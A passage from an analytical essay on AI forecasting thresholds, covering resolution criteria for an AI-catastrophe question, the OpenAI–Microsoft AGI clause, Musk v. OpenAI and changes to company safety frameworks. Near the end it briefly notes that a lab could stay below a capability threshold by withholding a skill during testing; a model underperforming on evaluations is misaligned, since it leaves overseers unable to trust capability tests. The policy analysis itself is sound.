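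AI Forecast Ledger and Todd scored different kinds of forecasts and found opposite errors. By September 2026 the ledger had settled five public predictions and counted four as missed, all too optimistic about AI, while Todd found that most people had expected too little. Todd mostly scored panels of experts, superforecasters and the public on numerical questions, whereas the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. One of the four misses is the prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. A defender could name companies that used agents that year, and the prediction included no test for whether that was enough.

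People can disagree about whether even a famous event resolves a question. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, AI researchers gave about 2054 as the median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's system solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, but Todd expects that official validation could take several years. A question with a December 2026 deadline would therefore resolve differently depending on whether it required a proof or the award of the prize.

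### Rewriting "AI catastrophe by 2035"

To turn this phrase into a question, the writer first needs a purpose. Suppose that a government wants to know how much to spend on emergency services and on testing models. Sudden loss of life is then what matters, and a slow slide into dictatorship needs a question of its own. The title could be "Will an AI system cause more than 50 deaths in a single incident by the end of 2035?", with two further questions for 1,000 and 10,000 deaths. The criteria could read:

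- **Dates.** The incident begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035. Deaths count if they occur within a year of its start.
- **Cause.** An official inquiry or a court finds that the deaths would probably not have happened without an AI system's advice or without an action that no person had approved.
- **One incident.** Deaths from the same attack, release or fault count together, wherever they happen. Failures of different copies of a model count together if the same fault caused them within 30 days.
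- **Toll.** The official figure decides. If officials publish only an estimate, its central value decides.
- **Judge.** Three people, whom the writer names at the start, rule on cases that these rules leave open, and they publish their reasons.
- **Missing evidence.** If an incident has plausibly passed a threshold but no inquiry has reported by the end of 2037, the judges use the best published estimate. If there is none, the question resolves as ambiguous. If there has been no such incident, it resolves as "No".
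- **Amendments.** The writer dates every change and keeps the old text visible. After an incident that a change could affect, only the judges may interpret the text.

The writer should then test the rules on awkward cases. An attack on hospital computers with an estimated toll of 60 resolves the first question as "Yes" and the other two as "No". A thousand separate accidents that kill one person each don't count unless a shared fault caused them within the same month. If that looks wrong for the government's purpose, the writer should change the rule before anyone makes a forecast. Howard's clairvoyant would still be unsure how to apply "probably" and what counts as approval, but she would know what the inquiry was going to say, which is enough to resolve the questions in most cases.

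Suppose an alarmed forecaster gives the three questions probabilities of 12, 4 and 1 per cent, and a sceptic gives them 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. They nearly agree about incidents that kill more than 50 people, but differ by a factor of ten over those that kill more than 10,000. They might not have discovered this if they had argued using the original phrase. The alarmed forecaster's figures also imply an 8 per cent chance that the worst incident will kill between 51 and 1,000 people, which an emergency planner can use directly.

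### Questions nobody can resolve

Good resolution criteria don't help if nobody is left to apply them. On a Metaculus question about whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, 168 forecasters together put the chance at 1 per cent. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent but cares only about her score should enter 0, because she will be scored only if humanity survives. Questions about the year 2100 have a milder version of this problem, since few of today's forecasters will live to see the result.

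Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose adding a second score, which measures how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgements. In one version, reciprocal scoring, organisers form two groups that can't communicate, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. If group B's median for an extinction question is 4 per cent, a member of group A who predicted 3 per cent has a squared error of 0.0001, and one who predicted 20 per cent has one of 0.0256. Organisers can pay out as soon as both groups have answered. The idea is that if the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one.

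Reciprocal scoring fails when both groups share a mistake, because it penalises anyone who avoids it. If organisers had used it to score the 2024 researchers on the unsolved mathematics problem, the best-scoring answer would have been close to 2054, and anyone who said 2026 would have done very badly. Reciprocal scores are therefore more trustworthy on subjects where the same kind of forecaster has a good record on questions that do resolve, and forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. Vague questions make the scores even less reliable. If the groups forecast "catastrophe" with no threshold, members have to guess both what the others mean by the word and what they expect to happen, and the score mixes the two guesses.

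Some questions can't be resolved because they concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a law prevented a disaster. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on such questions in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, to check a forecast of its effects. Success would be some reason to trust the same forecasters on real laws, but a game has fixed rules, and nobody has yet shown how much of the skill carries over.

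## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, under a contract worth billions of dollars that depended on whether AGI had arrived. The two companies changed their minds several times about who or what would decide this, and in April 2026 they removed the question from the contract.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs something more concrete than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's website later explained that the licence excluded AGI and that OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained it, but this left the threshold vague.

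A loose reading favoured OpenAI and a strict one favoured Microsoft, because an early declaration of AGI would have put OpenAI's best systems out of Microsoft's reach. Microsoft may not have worried much about this at first. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes an email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, called himself "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". If his colleagues agreed, giving up rights to AGI would have seemed a small concession.

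OpenAI's board, which would decide whether AGI had been reached, had a stake in the answer. According to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025), Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, on the strength of one impressive model. Lawyers for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, argued that the board had come under Microsoft's influence after most of its members left in November 2023, and would therefore put off declaring AGI forever. Both concerns were reasonable, because the definition was so vague that the board could have defended either decision.

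The companies reportedly then tried a measurable proxy for AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from an early declaration based on test scores and prevented OpenAI from ending the licence before it had the means to pay its investors. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* said the clause was so favourable to Microsoft that the partnership would last "basically forever". The article mistook the total for an annual figure, but even the total was far off. OpenAI was then losing money on revenues of about $4 billion a year, and even if all of that had been profit, reaching $100 billion at that rate would have taken 25 years.

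The proxy was less precise than it looked. A system may be able to generate profits that nobody has yet earned, so someone would have had to judge a forecast of future sales. The proxy also measured the wrong thing, since profit depends on prices as well as ability.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified a declaration. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI still gained from a loose reading of "AGI" and Microsoft from a strict one, but neither could now impose its reading. Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft.

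The panel could reject a premature declaration, but the announcement gave it no power to act if OpenAI never made one, the outcome Musk's lawyers had worried about. The announcement also didn't name the panel's members or publish the definition they would apply. The companies did make a declaration matter less by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

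Two months later, the companies replaced the panel with fixed dates. Under the terms in OpenAI (2026), *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Neither company now gains from any reading of "AGI", and Willison concludes that the clause is dead. The new terms also abandon the clause's original purpose. In 2019 OpenAI had meant to keep AGI out of commercial licences, but if it builds AGI in 2027, Microsoft can go on selling it for five years.

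### Musk v. OpenAI

*Complaint*, which Chu, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) filed for Musk in California, asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, a question the board had not decided. It cited GPT-4's scores, including the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. It also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

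Neither piece of evidence shows that GPT-4 met the charter's definition. Chu and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety" of valuable tasks, but the charter requires a system to outperform humans at most valuable work. An incomplete version of AGI may also not be AGI. If the report about the $100 billion proxy is right, the contract already used a different test, so a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI in the charter's sense might not have ended the licence.

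Musk dropped this suit and filed another in federal court in 2024. The new complaint, reposted by legalpdf as *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, asked the court to void the licence or, failing that, to decide whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and later models were AGI. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* had pointed out that it was unclear how any court or jury could decide that.

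OpenAI denied that its models were AGI, and its court filing of April 2025 described AGI in two ways. The opening paragraph mentions only "the ability to outperform humans", while a later one requires systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. Neither includes the charter's phrase "highly autonomous", so a system that needed constant supervision could qualify under the filing but not under the charter. OpenAI also denied a paragraph alleging that the licence left the board to decide whether AGI had been reached, without explaining which part was false.

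The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* notes that the new Microsoft terms came out on the Monday that jury selection began. Musk testified that OpenAI's for-profit arm was supposed to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that was the founders' understanding, they had no agreed test for the event that would end the for-profit arm. But the lawyers hardly argued about the definition. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* describes the concept as ever-present in the trial though it "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that this was not a technical case, because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

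On 18 May, after two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, emphasises that the jury did not rule on the merits. After two lawsuits, no court had decided whether any model was AGI.

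### Thresholds in company safety rules

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that a model with each capability requires. Each company runs the tests, announces the results and can change its own thresholds. The table paraphrases one threshold from each document.

| Threshold | Date | A model crosses it if |
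|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy and AI research | September 2023 | It shows low-level autonomous capabilities |
| | October 2024 | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or dramatically speed up AI progress |
| | March 2025 | As before, but the two conditions become separate thresholds |
| OpenAI, "High" risk from weapons | December 2023 | It helps people with basic training to create a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological threat, or helps an expert to develop a novel one |
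| | April 2025 | It helps novices to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021 |

Anthropic's wording became clearer and, on the first condition, much more demanding, since a model could show low-level autonomy long before it could do everything a junior researcher does. The word "fully" also gives the company a lot of room, because a model that lacks a single skill stays below the threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They knew the work better than any outsider, but they also worked for the company that would face the consequences of a "yes".

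OpenAI's change is harder to classify. Using the tools of 2021 as the baseline tightened the rule. If evaluators compared each model with the latest tools, including last year's chatbots, each could seem to add very little, and models could become dangerous through many small improvements without any one of them crossing the threshold. But OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological threats from the category, and it no longer counts helping experts develop novel threats as "High" unless the threat is dangerous enough for the next higher level.

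Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company in 2025 of quietly reducing its commitments, because its new framework required less testing of customised versions of its models. The framework also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, and it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI replied that it wanted to focus on severe harms it could measure, and that its usage policies would deal with persuasion. It promised to announce any relaxation publicly, and to relax requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept this promise.

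Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it gave up its pledge not to train more powerful models until it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while competitors continued. The company also said that its tests often could neither show that a model had crossed a threshold nor rule it out. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

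Kaplan's first reason would apply equally to a precise threshold. The second concerns vagueness, but a company can keep an ambiguous threshold by treating borderline cases as if they had crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later.

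### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about how far to settle such cases in advance. In a 1958 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a judge has to make a choice in these unclear cases, because the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle them. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" and explained why better drafting can't remove the problem. Legislators can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. If they never thought of toy cars, for example, they haven't weighed a child's pleasure in one against the quiet of the park.

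The founders of the OpenAI–Microsoft partnership were in this position in 2019. They could not foresee systems that win mathematics prizes but fail at routine office work, and they had not decided whether the clause was meant to protect the public, OpenAI's independence or its investors. Lon Fuller, Hart's main critic, objected that purpose matters even in cases that look clear. He asked whether the park rule would forbid a working army truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. A narrow trading program that earned $100 billion would be a similar case, because it would satisfy the reported proxy for AGI without being what people call AGI.

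In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, but they leave a judge to decide afterwards much of what a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", requires. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same question will come up often.

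| Way of deciding | Example | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | AGI is 800 of the 1,000 tasks | Train on the sampled tasks, or stop at 799 |
| Standard applied by a judge | "Most economically valuable work" | Choose a friendly judge, or delay the case |
| Panel | The 2025 agreement | Influence who sits on it, or never refer the question |
| Measurable proxy | $100 billion in profits | Change prices or accounting |
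| Fixed date | Payments through 2030 | Hard to exploit, but it ignores what happens |

By Kaplow's reasoning, the companies should have kept a standard for AGI, which would arrive only once, and Anthropic should have kept sharp rules for dangerous capabilities, which it checks with every major model. Both did nearly the reverse. The companies ended up with a date in their contract, probably because they had opposite interests and neither wanted to risk billions on a judgement. A date works well for dividing money, which is just as useful whether or not AGI has arrived, but it would be a poor safety rule because models don't become dangerous on a fixed date. Anthropic moved towards judgement because it could not measure the capability well enough to apply the rule. Kaplow's argument assumes that a rule is easy to apply once written, which isn't yet true of rules that depend on tests for dangerous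 capabilities.

### In defence of an arbitrary line

If someone proposes 800 tasks as the threshold for AGI, the question "why not 799?" is no reason to reject that number, because the same question applies to every other number. Oliver Wendell Holmes made this point in a 1928 US Supreme Court dissent. He wrote that a line between night and day or childhood and maturity looks arbitrary when considered alone, but when a line is needed and there is no exact way to fix it, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is very wide of any reasonable mark. A voting age of 18, for example, is arbitrary compared with 17 or 19, but not compared with 5 or 50.

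A sharp line also lets people plan, and it means similar cases are judged the same way whoever is judging. For AI, its greatest advantage is that it is hard to bend without anyone noticing. A company that has promised to act at 800 tasks must either act or publicly change the number, but if it has promised to act when its systems become "highly capable", it can wait indefinitely.

Sharp lines lead to mistakes in cases near the line. Some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than many adults, and a system that does 799 tasks may be more dangerous than one that does 805 different ones. People also adjust their behaviour to the line. Many French labour laws apply to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in a 2016 study that an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size. An AI laboratory could stay below a threshold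 more easily than a factory, by withholding a skill during testing or by choosing when to test. Sharp lines also go out of date, like the dollar figure in California's definition of a catastrophe.

These objections are much weaker if crossing the threshold only triggers a closer look than if it decides everything at once. Suppose a law requires an outside panel to examine any system that does 500 of the tasks, and the panel then decides by a standard whether the system needs stricter safeguards. Miscounting by one task would at worst delay an examination or cause an unnecessary one, and the developer couldn't avoid the panel by declining to declare anything, as OpenAI could have done under the 2025 agreement. The developer could still hold a system at 499 tasks, but it would have to give up a good deal of ability just to avoid an examination. The panel would need members whom the developer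 doesn't choose, and it would have to publish its reasons so that people could see whether it applied the same standard to the next system.
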